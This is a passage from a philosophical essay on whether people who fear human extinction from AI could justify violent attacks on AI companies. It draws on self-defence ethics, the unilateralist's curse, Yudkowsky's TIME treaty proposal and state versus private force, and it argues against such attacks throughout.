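A critic might reply that self-defence can be justified even when it is unlikely to succeed. Suzanne Uniacke's *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success* (2014) argues that a government needs a reasonable prospect of success before it goes to war, but a person under attack may fight back even if the chance of surviving is low. This helps the critic if an attack on an AI company is more like personal self-defence than war. But it seems closer to war in one important respect, because the attacker would be deciding for billions of people who would have to live with the results.

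Uniacke's modest standard for personal self-defence still requires people to believe that their force can fend off the threat "to some extent" (quoted in Husak 2018, *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*). A believer in high extinction risk who agrees with Yudkowsky that an attack would achieve nothing does not meet that standard.

Some philosophers find that test too strict. Daniel Statman imagines a man called Wayne, surrounded by people who have come to kill him. Wayne has enough bullets to shoot one or two of them but no hope of escape. If force must be necessary to protect his life, he apparently has to submit, because shooting can't protect it. Statman thinks a theory with this result must be wrong, and he argues that Wayne can still defend his honour. Helen Frowe discusses a similar case, retold in *Honorable Survivors* (2022), in which a woman can't stop a rapist but breaks his wrist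 while resisting. Almost everyone thinks she may do this. Other philosophers explain such resistance as a fitting protest against the wrong, while Joseph Bowen has criticised the appeal to honour.

The early donor who commented on nablatheta's post made a similar argument about AI. People at Yudkowsky's institute had described how to face likely extinction as "death with dignity". The donor observed that this phrase leaves open what dignity requires, and that for many people, dying in "a futile blaze of glory" is a classic way to keep one's dignity.

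Wayne's case differs morally from an attack on a developer. His attackers are knowingly trying to kill him, so shooting at them is a response to their contempt for his life. A developer who thinks the work will benefit everyone shows no such contempt. Wayne also has nothing left to lose, while someone who attacks a company to prevent extinction could damage other people's efforts to prevent it. Frowe, who allows the woman's resistance, denies that a person is liable to harm that can't avert the threat or serve some other defensive purpose. In her example, someone has already swallowed a fatal dose of poison, and killing the poisoner would accomplish nothing.

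The believer would also be defending other people, most of whom would refuse this kind of help. Several philosophers think a rescuer needs the consent of the people being defended, or at least must not act against their wishes. But if a man is beating his five adult children and four of them refuse help, it still seems right to protect the fifth. The requirement might therefore be met if a few people welcomed an attack and it could protect them. But it is hard to see how one person could vindicate the honour of billions by doing something those people find shameful.

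### Whether "it would not work" is a moral reason

Critics such as Campbell are not reassured when someone who believes AI extinction risk is high says that violence would be ineffective. Campbell calls this position tactical restraint. The critics' worry is reasonable, because someone whose only objection to an attack is that it would fail might support one that would succeed.

Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, replies that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". He mocks critics who demand a promise to condemn violence even if it worked, comparing them to someone who asks their partner, "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and is upset at having to ask.

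His point that people dwell on the less obvious objection explains why someone might give only the practical reason. A woman who tells her brother not to rob a bank because he'll get caught probably doesn't approve of bank robbery. She may have chosen the reason most likely to stop him. Similarly, someone tempted to attack an AI company may have already decided that the stakes override ordinary morality, and might listen only to an argument that the attack would fail.

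But the explanation doesn't show that everyone who gives only the practical reason also has a moral one. To find out, critics have to look at what else the person has said and done. After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and his family. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". Both are moral objections that don't depend on whether the attack would have slowed AI development.

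Campbell's distinction between tactical and moral restraint also overlooks that some practical reasons are moral. The objection that an attack would make the movement look bad is tactical, but the objection that it would hurt people and save nobody is moral, since the ethics of self-defence forbids pointless harm. For a consequentialist, this second objection may be the whole moral case against the attack. A threshold deontologist who thinks eight billion lives exceed the threshold also needs it, because the rule against killing no longer settles the question.

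Mowshowitz rejects political violence with "no exceptions", though he allows the force states need to enforce the law. If he means that private violence would be wrong even if it were certain to save everyone, he has to accept the most uncomfortable implication of absolutism. If he means only that it would be wrong even if it slowed AI development, many threshold deontologists could agree with him.

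One commenter on nablatheta's post thought the practical arguments were irrelevant, calling the deontological reason "the only real reason" and saying that people in AI safety refrain from bombing data centres because they don't like violence. This is probably close to the truth about their motives, since few people's refusal to murder depends on research into whether it works. But the practical arguments still matter, because a person who feels no such aversion, or who has decided that saving humanity overrides it, still needs to know whether the attack would save anyone.

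## Acting alone on a judgement that may be wrong

Even if a person concludes that attacking an AI company would save lives and that no moral rule forbids it, the argument still needs premise 5, which permits them to act on their own judgement of the other four premises. Few people would give that permission to a stranger who had a plan to save the world, and the stranger also has good reasons not to claim it.

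### What a high p(doom) leaves uncertain

Someone considering an attack can be wrong about how likely AI is to kill everyone, what the attack would do, or which moral view is right. Settling one of these questions usually does little to settle the others. A person could become 95% sure of extinction by studying how companies train AI systems and how poorly anyone understands the results. They wouldn't learn from this how Congress, the Chinese government or a rival company would react to an arson attack. They could reasonably think the attack was as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, just as they could have when they put the risk at 5%.

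People have been right about a danger before but wrong about how to prevent it. Yudkowsky recalls in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a tyrannical world government could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons. Their fear was reasonable, but international agreements slowed the spread of the weapons for decades without one.

Confidence in the forecast also adds surprisingly little to confidence in the argument as a whole. Suppose someone is 95% sure of premise 1 and 60% sure of each of premises 2, 3 and 4, and the four are independent. The chance that all of them are true is:

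0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 20.5%

Complete certainty about AI would raise this probability only to 21.6%. With eight billion lives at stake, someone might accept those odds if failure would do little harm. But if premise 2 is false, the attack might make extinction more likely.

Moral uncertainty is harder to handle, because philosophers disagree about how people should act when they don't know which moral view is true. One option is to follow the view that seems most likely. Another is to consider every plausible view, giving more weight to likelier views and to more serious wrongs. Under the second approach, a person who is 80% confident that only consequences matter still has to allow for the 20% chance that killing an innocent person is gravely wrong whatever the results.

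A critic could use the same approach to argue for violence, since even a small chance that only consequences matter might outweigh everything else when humanity's survival is at stake. But a person who can't tell whether an attack would raise or lower the risk of extinction has no clear reason to attack based on consequences, and the chance that killing is wrong in itself is a reason not to.

### The unilateralist's curse

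Mistakes become more dangerous when many people can act separately. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which everyone wants what is best for all, and any member could do something that affects them all. If the act is harmful, most members will probably realise this, but it can still happen if just one doesn't. The paper calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two, whose descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

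The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each person's estimate of an act's value is its true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If a harmful act looks good to each person with probability p, and N people judge it independently, then:

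P(someone does it) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten people each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With 100 people, it is above 99.9%.

In a large group, an attack can be likely even if each person's chance of error is very small. If 100,000 people fear extinction from AI and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of wrongly deciding to attack someone, the probability of at least one attack is about 86%, even though practically everyone in the movement opposes violence.

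These figures assume that people make mistakes independently, which is unrealistic for people who read the same essays and talk to one another. If all ten people in the first example always made the same mistakes, the probability would fall back to 10%. For a real group, it would usually be between the two figures.

Nobody in the model is selfish, and people underestimate the act's value as often as they overestimate it. Their average estimate may be quite accurate, but the highest estimate determines whether the act happens. Someone who finds that they alone favour an attack should therefore suspect that their own estimate is mistaken. They also lose less than they might fear by holding back, because if the act were good, other people would probably see that too.

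The curse is worse when an act is irreversible, as a killing is, because the rest of the group can't correct one member's mistake. A person who keeps reconsidering such an act also has many chances to make the wrong choice, and changing their mind afterwards won't undo it. If someone had a 1% chance each month of wrongly talking themselves into an attack, and each month's thinking were independent, their chance of doing so within five years would be 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%.

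### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the curse. The most obvious way to follow it is to share information and reasoning before anyone acts. This often fails, because people may not know who else is considering the act, and they can still disagree after a full discussion. Sharing works especially badly for violence, because planning an attack with others is a crime, which gives a would-be attacker a strong motive to hide the plan from anyone who might find a flaw in it.

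A person can also correct for the curse without consulting anyone. They assume that their estimate is the highest in the group, since only then would their decision make the difference, and ask what the act would be worth if that were so. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the value of the act and people's errors both follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should go ahead if their estimate is above zero. If two people can, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. Nobody could calculate a threshold like this for an attack on an AI company, but the more people there are who could carry one out, the stronger the case for it has to look.

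The third remedy changes how people act without changing what they believe. Bostrom and colleagues summarise it as "comply in action, defy in thought". People might defer to existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go and respect the result. In 1974, for instance, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference the following February produced guidelines.

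People who fear extinction would vote against an attack on an AI company, since almost all the prominent ones reject violence. The wider public is less united. Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, says polls show that large numbers of people no longer firmly oppose political violence, and that Instagram commenters cheered the first attack on Altman's home for reasons unrelated to extinction. Someone who wanted to justify an attack could therefore imagine a vote among people likely to approve it. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the voters should be everyone able to act or everyone affected, but the attacker could not choose the voters under either rule.

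People can adopt these remedies without first settling their moral uncertainty. Someone who thinks right acts are those that follow the most beneficial set of rules could treat a rule against acting alone as a moral principle, while people with other moral views could use it as a practical guard against error.

### Whether acting alone usually turns out well

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the curse is overrated. It lists people whose independent acts did great good, including Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It also argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the wish to fit in already discourage people from acting alone, and that a principle of conformity would discourage them further.

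Bostrom and colleagues partly agree. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They concede that following the principle might have meant keeping quiet, and that people acting alone may have done more good than harm overall, though they suggest that the successes may be remembered better than the failures.

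According to a comment on the essay, Ellsberg's case differs from the model because many of those who kept the documents secret had taken part in what the documents revealed, so they may not have been judging by the common good. A would-be attacker could say the same about AI executives, who have money and reputations at stake. But the attacker can't dismiss other people who fear extinction on those grounds, since they want to prevent the same catastrophe. Nearly all of them think violence is a mistake.

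In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) explains why society can often tolerate individual misjudgements. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for development, because later testing can catch the dangers. The economy likewise benefits from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that will probably fail. With violence, nobody reviews the decision to attack before someone is hurt.

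People who fear AI also have a legitimate complaint based on the curse. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where a technology is new, poorly regulated and capable of rare but extreme harm, and gives future AI as an example. If several companies could build superintelligence, the one that most underestimates the danger may be the most likely to build it. But an attacker who responded with violence would be taking a reckless gamble too, and the remedies for the curse would restrain both the company and the attacker.

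### Fixed rules for unreliable minds

Real people are also biased in their own favour, which the basic model leaves out. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that humans evolved to believe they are seeking power for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves. He describes people as running on "corrupted hardware". The bias affects the planner's own judgement, so a plan that benefits the planner can seem plainly noble to them. Yudkowsky's solution is the rule "do not murder even for the good of the tribe".

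The essay offers no experimental evidence for this account of evolution, but the rule doesn't depend on it. An attacker who sincerely wanted to save humanity might also want to be a hero, take revenge or prove they weren't a coward, and might not notice how much these desires affected their estimate of what an attack would achieve.

In *Ethical Injunctions*, written later the same month, Yudkowsky argues that a careful person can't solve this problem by allowing for their own bias and calculating again, because the second calculation takes place in the same unreliable mind. He compares the situation to a fair lottery, where some tickets win but buying one isn't justified because nobody can tell beforehand which they are. He also observes that people who think they have outgrown ordinary ethics always seem to argue for looser rules.

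A fixed rule against killing can work better than judging each case separately. Suppose that killing someone for the greater good is right in one of every 1,000 cases where a person considers it, and that people judge 95% of cases correctly. In 100,000 cases, killing is right in 100, and people recognise 95 of them. They also wrongly conclude that killing is right in 4,995 of the other 99,900 cases. So when killing seems right, it is right in only 95 of 5,090 cases, or about 2%. These numbers are invented, but whenever genuine exceptions are rare, most apparent exceptions will be mistakes unless people's judgement is extremely accurate.

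A rule may also serve purposes that the person breaking it hasn't considered. The writer G. K. Chesterton advised reformers not to remove a fence until they knew why someone had put it up. A person who thinks they know why people forbid political violence may know only one of the reasons. Another might be that the rule gives people a clear place to stop. Someone who burns an empty building to save the world, and sees AI development continue, will find it harder to explain why they shouldn't do something worse.

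Respect for existing rules can also protect bad ones. People in the 1950s could have used the same reasoning to defend the taboo on homosexuality. A rule's age is therefore only weak evidence in its favour. The rule against killing has much better support, because anyone can see whom it protects.

### If one person may, everyone may

People who fear extinction from AI aren't the only ones who think the world depends on their cause. In the LessWrong discussion *Sarah Connor and Existential Risk* (2011), a commenter says that countless people have thought they had to kill a nonviolent person to save the world. The commenter knows of no evidence that any of them was right, and of plenty of evidence that people like them have been wrong. nablatheta concedes that some people throughout history who believed they were fighting evil to save their country or the world were right.

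If everyone who sincerely believes that humanity's survival is at stake were allowed to use violence, people on every side would be allowed to use it. Someone who thinks only superintelligence can save humanity from some other disaster would be allowed to attack people campaigning to ban superintelligence. Limiting the permission to those who are right would not help, because people on every side think they are right.

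The argument is weaker against violence in response to a wrong that anyone can see. Another commenter in the 2011 discussion imagines a slave society in which a popular speaker is winning support for mass killing and castration, and anyone who argues back will be punished. The commenter thinks assassination would be the right response, and many people would agree, or at least hesitate to condemn it. But even if violence is justified against an open atrocity when peaceful opposition is impossible, that doesn't justify violence based on a disputed forecast when people can campaign freely.

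People would also have less trust in anyone who claimed such a permission. Another participant in the discussion argues that if others know you abandon your ethics whenever you think the world is at stake, even your allies won't trust you at those times. This would seriously hamper a movement that needs rival governments to trust its advice.

### Uncertainty about doing nothing

Holding back can also be a mistake, and a catastrophic one if an attack would have prevented extinction. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that inaction can suffer from a similar curse. When a project needs everyone's cooperation, one person who underrates it can block it, much as a single permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. But a person who declines to attack an AI company doesn't block anything, because others remain free to act. An attacker is more likely to spoil a joint effort, since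 one crime could wreck negotiations that depend on the patience of many governments.

The objection succeeds against anyone who uses doubt as an excuse to do nothing. A person who sees even a modest chance of extinction has a strong reason to try to prevent it. Lawful campaigning suits someone who may be mistaken, because other people can examine their proposals and improve or reject them.

The same point answers critics who ask why anyone who distrusts their own judgement about violence should trust their own p(doom). They shouldn't trust it completely, but someone who lobbies for a treaty because of a mistaken forecast has to convince thousands of others before anything happens, and any of them might notice the mistake. A comment on the essay defending unilateral action summarises this as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally."

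### War and rescue

People use force in wars and rescues without waiting for certainty. In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky describes how Knut Haukelid and other Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry in the Second World War to keep its cargo of heavy water from Nazi Germany's nuclear programme. Eighteen people died. The saboteurs had considered warning a watchman who had helped them, but decided this might endanger the mission. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very probably wouldn't have built the bomb even if the ferry had got through, yet he can't bring himself to condemn the saboteurs' actions.

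The case shows that it would be unreasonable to demand certainty, and that the rule against killing innocent people is hard to apply without exception. It gives much less support to premise 5, because Haukelid was fighting for an Allied command in a war already under way, so the decision didn't rest on one person's forecast.

Rescuers often act alone. A passer-by who breaks a car window to free a child on a hot day might be wrong about the danger, but any other passer-by could check, and breaking the window will certainly let the child out. If the child was fine, someone can replace the glass. An attack on an AI company has none of these features, so a person can approve of the rescue and still reject the attack.

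### People who are nearly certain

Someone who is almost sure that AI will kill everyone is usually not as sure what an attack would do. Warnings about human error apply as strongly as ever to their beliefs about the attack's effects, even though they may feel exempt.

A few people might be nearly certain of both. In the invented example about killing for the greater good, even people who judged 99.9% of cases correctly would be right only half the time when they thought killing was justified. Feeling certain doesn't show that someone is that reliable, since people who wrongly believed they were saving the world presumably felt certain too.

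One participant in *Sarah Connor and Existential Risk* raised a harder case. The participant argued that it is usually better to wait until someone else throws the first punch, because you may have misread the situation and nobody need get hurt. But if the first punch is the creation of a hostile superintelligence, there will be no chance to hit back. The participant stressed that this was hypothetical and didn't advocate killing researchers. In reply, the participant was asked when a human could reliably know that they were in such a situation.

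The reply that a person acting alone may be wrong is convincing for anyone deciding in real life, but it doesn't deal with a hypothetical case where the person knows that the attack is necessary and will work. Yudkowsky considers telling philosophers that people can never have such knowledge, but admits that this seems like a dodge. He also doubts that he can endorse a rule that would bind people whatever they know. Human fallibility therefore creates a very strong presumption against acting alone, but not an absolute ban. Anyone who wants to forbid the attack even in the hypothetical case has to argue that killing is wrong in itself.

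## Force used by states and violence by private persons

People who distrust private judgement about violence may still want governments to use force. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would need enforcement, which could mean missile strikes as a last resort. Critics say that anyone who accepts this has accepted violence, and so can object to private attacks only because they work less well. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes phrygian's argument that someone who has defended a plan to "nuke other countries" can reject smaller acts of violence only because "they aren't as effective". The dispute over strikes on other countries goes back to 2023.

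### What Yudkowsky proposed in TIME

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little, and published his own proposal in TIME on 29 March. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, including those by governments and militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. If intelligence showed that "a country outside the agreement" was building a cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

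In the next paragraph, he wrote that diplomats should state explicitly that preventing extinction from AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He added that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

Some people took this as a proposal to use nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky explained two days later that he meant the risk that the other country would retaliate. Under his proposal, the allies would strike with conventional weapons, even if that country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he complains that opponents have since invented quotations in which he calls for "bombing" or "nuking" data centres.

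His complaint about "nuking" is stronger than his complaint about "bombing data centres". An airstrike is a kind of bombing, but the phrase leaves out the governments and the ban they would be enforcing, so it could equally describe a private person's attack with a truck bomb. The nuclear version has a source outside TIME. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, Yudkowsky had said in a podcast that a world that survives might have a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster. Yudkowsky later withdrew the remark.

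### The critics' best case

John Alioto, an AI engineer, made a more careful case against the article in Liron Shapira's *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a debate held days after the April 2026 attack on Altman's home. He argued that an airstrike on a data centre is violence because people work there, even if the strike is legal and justified, but he didn't accuse Yudkowsky of encouraging crime. He said a policy of shooting trespassers who threaten vital infrastructure is also violence, although he thought it was justified.

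His best objection was that the article doesn't exempt allies, civilians or countries that never signed from being bombed, and doesn't require a vote before a strike. If France stayed out of the treaty and built a large cluster in Paris, any signatory could apparently bomb Paris on the word of its own intelligence agencies. Shapira, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50%, had been defending a milder policy, in which the world's governments vote for a treaty and then punish anyone who violates it. He conceded that if only the United States and China had agreed, it would arguably be lawless for them to bomb France or Russia.

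Alioto read the article correctly on this point. Yudkowsky confirmed in his clarification that he meant to include countries that hadn't signed. He acknowledged that most treaties bind only their signatories, and he called an alliance that threatened other countries "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned that strike as a violation of the UN Charter, which makes it an awkward choice for someone who relies on the difference between lawful and unlawful force.

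Critics can also use the passage about nuclear war to make an argument about scale. Suppose a strike on a data centre carried a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, which is ten million expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, the strike would still save lives in expectation if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. If expected deaths are all that matter, phrygian is right that state force and private violence differ only in how well they work.

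Most people reject that conclusion, just as they distinguish police from vigilantes. But sharing an intuition doesn't explain it, so Yudkowsky needs to say how force used by states differs from violence by private persons.

### Predictable and avoidable force

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* opens with a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. People who refuse to pay are fined, those who refuse to pay the fine are jailed, and those who try to escape from jail are shot. Yudkowsky agrees that government rests on violence, and that a bullet does no less damage when a person in uniform fires it. He cares whether people can know how to stay safe. In a well-run country, force comes from a few sources, such as the nation, state, county and city, and an ordinary person can learn and obey their rules, but nobody can learn the rules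 of every stranger who might attack them.

Laws can still be unjust. A peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest is wronged, but can at least avoid violence by complying. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that whether force is lawful doesn't always settle whether it is right, and that one could make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery. He still thinks lawfulness matters. He opposes laws that stop people building homes, for example, but doesn't endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces them.

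A ban on superintelligence could be fairly predictable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement written at Yudkowsky's institute. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and require approval for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, a powerful AI chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so nobody would break this rule by accident with a home computer.

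A coalition led by the United States and China would pressure countries that refused to comply, for example with sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. An executive could avoid these measures by staying within the limits, whereas no rule Altman could have followed would have prevented the firebomb attack on his home. But the draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence. Such research is harder to define than a number of chips, so people would find it harder to know when they were breaking the law.

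Yudkowsky's concern with predictability also explains why he mentioned airstrikes. Alioto would have accepted the phrase "sufficient enforcement", which he agreed could include military action, because readers would be less likely to misinterpret it. He thought talk of violence belonged in private conversations with presidents. Yudkowsky replies that wars start when governments fail to predict what will provoke force. He cites one account of 1939 in which Hitler mistook Britain's polite warnings about Poland for weakness. A commenter disputes the details, since Hitler's foreign minister had assured him that Britain was bluffing, but in both accounts Hitler misjudged what Britain would do.

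Shapira adds that vague wording might produce a treaty with trivial penalties, such as a billion-dollar fine that a country would pay if it expected superintelligence to make it rich.

These are good reasons for governments to be explicit with one another, but weaker reasons for a private citizen to be explicit in a magazine, because someone without an army can't deter anyone by publishing an article. Yudkowsky also gives a better reason, which is that people who propose a law should be honest about the force behind it so that others can argue that the law doesn't justify that force.

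Force can be predictable and avoidable without being legitimate. Shopkeepers facing a protection racket can know that nobody will burn down their shops if they pay. An armed group could likewise publish its demands and promise to spare any AI researcher who resigned. Limiting legitimate force to a short list of sources rules out such threats. Without that limit, people would face demands from every group with an urgent cause, and nobody could keep track of them all, let alone satisfy them.

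### Why the ban has to be worldwide

Yudkowsky also claims that only force backed by states could stop superintelligence. He thinks the right level of government depends on whom a product endangers. A product that harms only willing customers is a matter for them and the company. Cigarette smoke harms people nearby, so cities and countries can try different rules. Superintelligence would endanger everyone, so governments have to deal with it through treaties.

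A private attacker can't impose a rule everywhere, and other companies would keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably delay AI development by a couple of years. An attack on one American company would presumably cause a much shorter delay than either pause.

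Yudkowsky compares the problem to the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1945 many people feared that if every country acquired them, someone would eventually use them. They built a coalition for international controls rather than attack the owners of uranium mines, because such attacks would have left every government with the same reasons to want a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union hated each other, but they cooperated on many of these controls because neither side's leaders expected to fare well in a nuclear war.

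The comparison shows that fear of global catastrophe can lead to effective diplomacy, but it gives less reason to expect a ban on superintelligence to succeed. One commenter on the essay points out that AI offers companies enormous profits and that the AI business is easier to enter than the nuclear business. Another notes that earlier agreements followed disasters or near-disasters. The Cuban Missile Crisis came before the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and a gas attack on the Iraqi town of Halabja in 1988 helped bring about the Chemical Weapons Convention. In April 2026, this commenter thought AI had not yet caused anything comparable.

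Nuclear controls could also survive some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, a single failure of the ban would kill everyone. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that leaders who understood the danger wouldn't want to build superintelligence, and that an alliance could deter leaders who didn't understand it. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement. The strike shows that governments sometimes use force to prevent proliferation, but a ban on superintelligence would require them to do so every time it was necessary.

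Private attacks would be unpredictable and answerable to nobody even if no government could enforce a ban, and even if the attacks slowed AI development. This is a reason to object to private violence whether or not it works, and phrygian's charge overlooks it. Yudkowsky partly invites the mistake by offering "It would not work" as the one analysis that answers everybody. He chose that answer because an appeal to believers' morals would not convince some people.

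But he can't treat the lack of legitimacy as an absolute objection, since he accepts that there is a case for John Brown. Someone sure that an attack would save everyone could say that the stakes outweighed its lack of legitimacy. Answering that person requires the moral rules against killing and the reasons to distrust a lone attacker's certainty.

### Rebels and lawless states

One commenter who criticizes Yudkowsky's distinction agrees that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denies that it always comes from states. The commenter's example is the English Civil War of the 1640s, in which Parliament fought King Charles I. According to the commenter, Parliament's use of force was legitimate because it upheld rules that the king was breaking, not because Parliament was already part of the state. The commenter also does not hope that sane people without recourse will hold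 back "against people who seem to be trying to kill everyone".

Readers made a similar point about the American Revolution. One had learned that the colonists declared a new government and then merely defended it. Another replied that the fighting at Lexington and Concord began in April 1775 and the invasion of Quebec in June, but the colonists didn't declare independence until July 1776. However, they did have a representative body before the fighting began, the First Continental Congress, which met in September 1774. The Congress later justified the rebellion by appealing to rights that English law already recognised.

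These cases show that legitimacy doesn't belong only to established governments. But Parliament and the Congress were assemblies that claimed to speak for large numbers of people and gave public reasons for what they did. A person who attacks an AI executive acts without the authority of any such assembly. The colonists also complained that they had no representatives in the Parliament that taxed them, whereas Americans who oppose superintelligence can vote, lobby and sue.

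One reader raised a different difficulty. The reader found it strangely hard to see why lawful violence should be any different from unlawful violence, and realised the next day that this came from living in Russia. According to the reader, laws there are so broad that everybody breaks some of them, so officials can punish whomever they like and call it the rule of law, and obeying the rules is no protection.

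Yudkowsky says he is describing a well-functioning state, not every actual country, so force used by a lawless state lacks the qualities he values. An AI ban might give such a state new excuses to punish people. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, though they think it is smaller than the risk on the current path.

The Russian reader thought a ban might still work in Russia if Vladimir Putin believed that superintelligence would ruin his hopes of living to 150. A dictator's fear for his own life could make the ban effective, but it wouldn't make its enforcement just. Unjust enforcement would give Russians a complaint against their government but no reason to attack AI developers.

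### If no treaty comes in time

Another commenter on the essay asked what people should do "when the Law refuses to act", since technology companies have the money to block almost any legislation. Yudkowsky can't dismiss this as a remote possibility, because he wrote in 2023 that he didn't expect governments to adopt his proposal and that he expected everyone to die. Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist.

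Someone this pessimistic can't take much comfort in a treaty that may never exist, but an attack lacks a treaty's advantages even if the treaty fails. The attacker still can't stop the work in other countries and threatens people without any public authority. People who lose a vote also still have recourse, because they can return with better evidence and try again.

The argument that people should rely on the law instead of violence is weakest if superintelligence arrives before the legal process can finish, because people whose lawful efforts had failed couldn't try again. Even then, an attack would help only if it gained time that somebody could use.

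Political will can also change faster than a pessimist expects. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement partly so that governments would have something ready if they suddenly wanted to act, and they describe stages leading up to the full agreement. This preparation makes sense even to someone who thinks governments probably won't want to act.

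A person who accepts state force is committed to accepting private violence only if their sole reason is that they expect state force to save lives, and they think a private attack would save lives too. Someone who wants force to follow public rules, and wants people to know how to avoid it, can consistently support a state-enforced ban and reject private attacks.

Alioto's example of Paris is harder to answer. Bombing a country that never agreed to the ban would be state force, but it might not be lawful, even if the allies called it enforcement. Defenders of the strike would have to argue that the allies were protecting their own people from a deadly threat, after a clear warning and failed negotiations. Even if that argument justified the strike, it would apply to governments that had first given the other country a chance to stop. It wouldn't authorise one of their citizens to attack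 a company at home.

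## Whether refusing violence shows that the belief is insincere

A person can consistently fear extinction from AI, want governments to ban superintelligence and reject private attacks. That consistency doesn't prove sincerity, because a careful liar can be consistent too. Critics who use the sincerity test think that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would support violence, so anyone who refuses it must be lying. A single sincere pacifist who expects extinction would disprove that rule. But a critic can still make the weaker claim that refusing violence makes a person less likely to be sincere, even if it doesn't prove insincerity.

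### How much a refusal reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how large the effect would be. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker sincerely believes the warning, and then learns that the speaker has never been violent. Let r be the share of sincere believers who would turn violent, and assume that people who only pretend to believe never do. Then:

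P(sincere, given peaceful) = 0.5 × (1 − r) ÷ [0.5 × (1 − r) + 0.5] = (1 − r) ÷ (2 − r)

The result depends entirely on r:

| Share of sincere believers who would turn violent | Chance that a peaceful speaker is sincere |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 49.998% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 47.4% |
| 1 in 2 | 33.3% |
| 9 in 10 | 9.1% |

If 1 in 10,000 sincere believers would turn violent, a listener learns almost nothing about a speaker's sincerity from their refusal of violence. If the listener starts out 50% confident that the speaker is sincere, a third of sincere believers would have to turn violent for that estimate to fall to 40%. A listener with other reasons to trust the speaker would change their mind less. Starting from 90%, the estimate falls only to 82% even if half of all sincere believers would turn violent.

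The two sides disagree about r, so the calculation can't settle their argument. A critic who thinks the forecast plainly commits people to violence will choose a high value and find every refusal suspicious, while someone who thinks an attack would be useless or wrong will choose a value near zero.

A critic might answer that the test is about supporting violence, which is easier than committing it, so the rate should be higher. But sincere people who secretly approved of violence would have good reasons to condemn it in public, such as avoiding police attention. Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, reports that some critics dismiss believers' condemnations as public relations. Those critics can't also use the condemnations as evidence that believers doubt the forecast, because believers who secretly support violence would pass the sincerity test.

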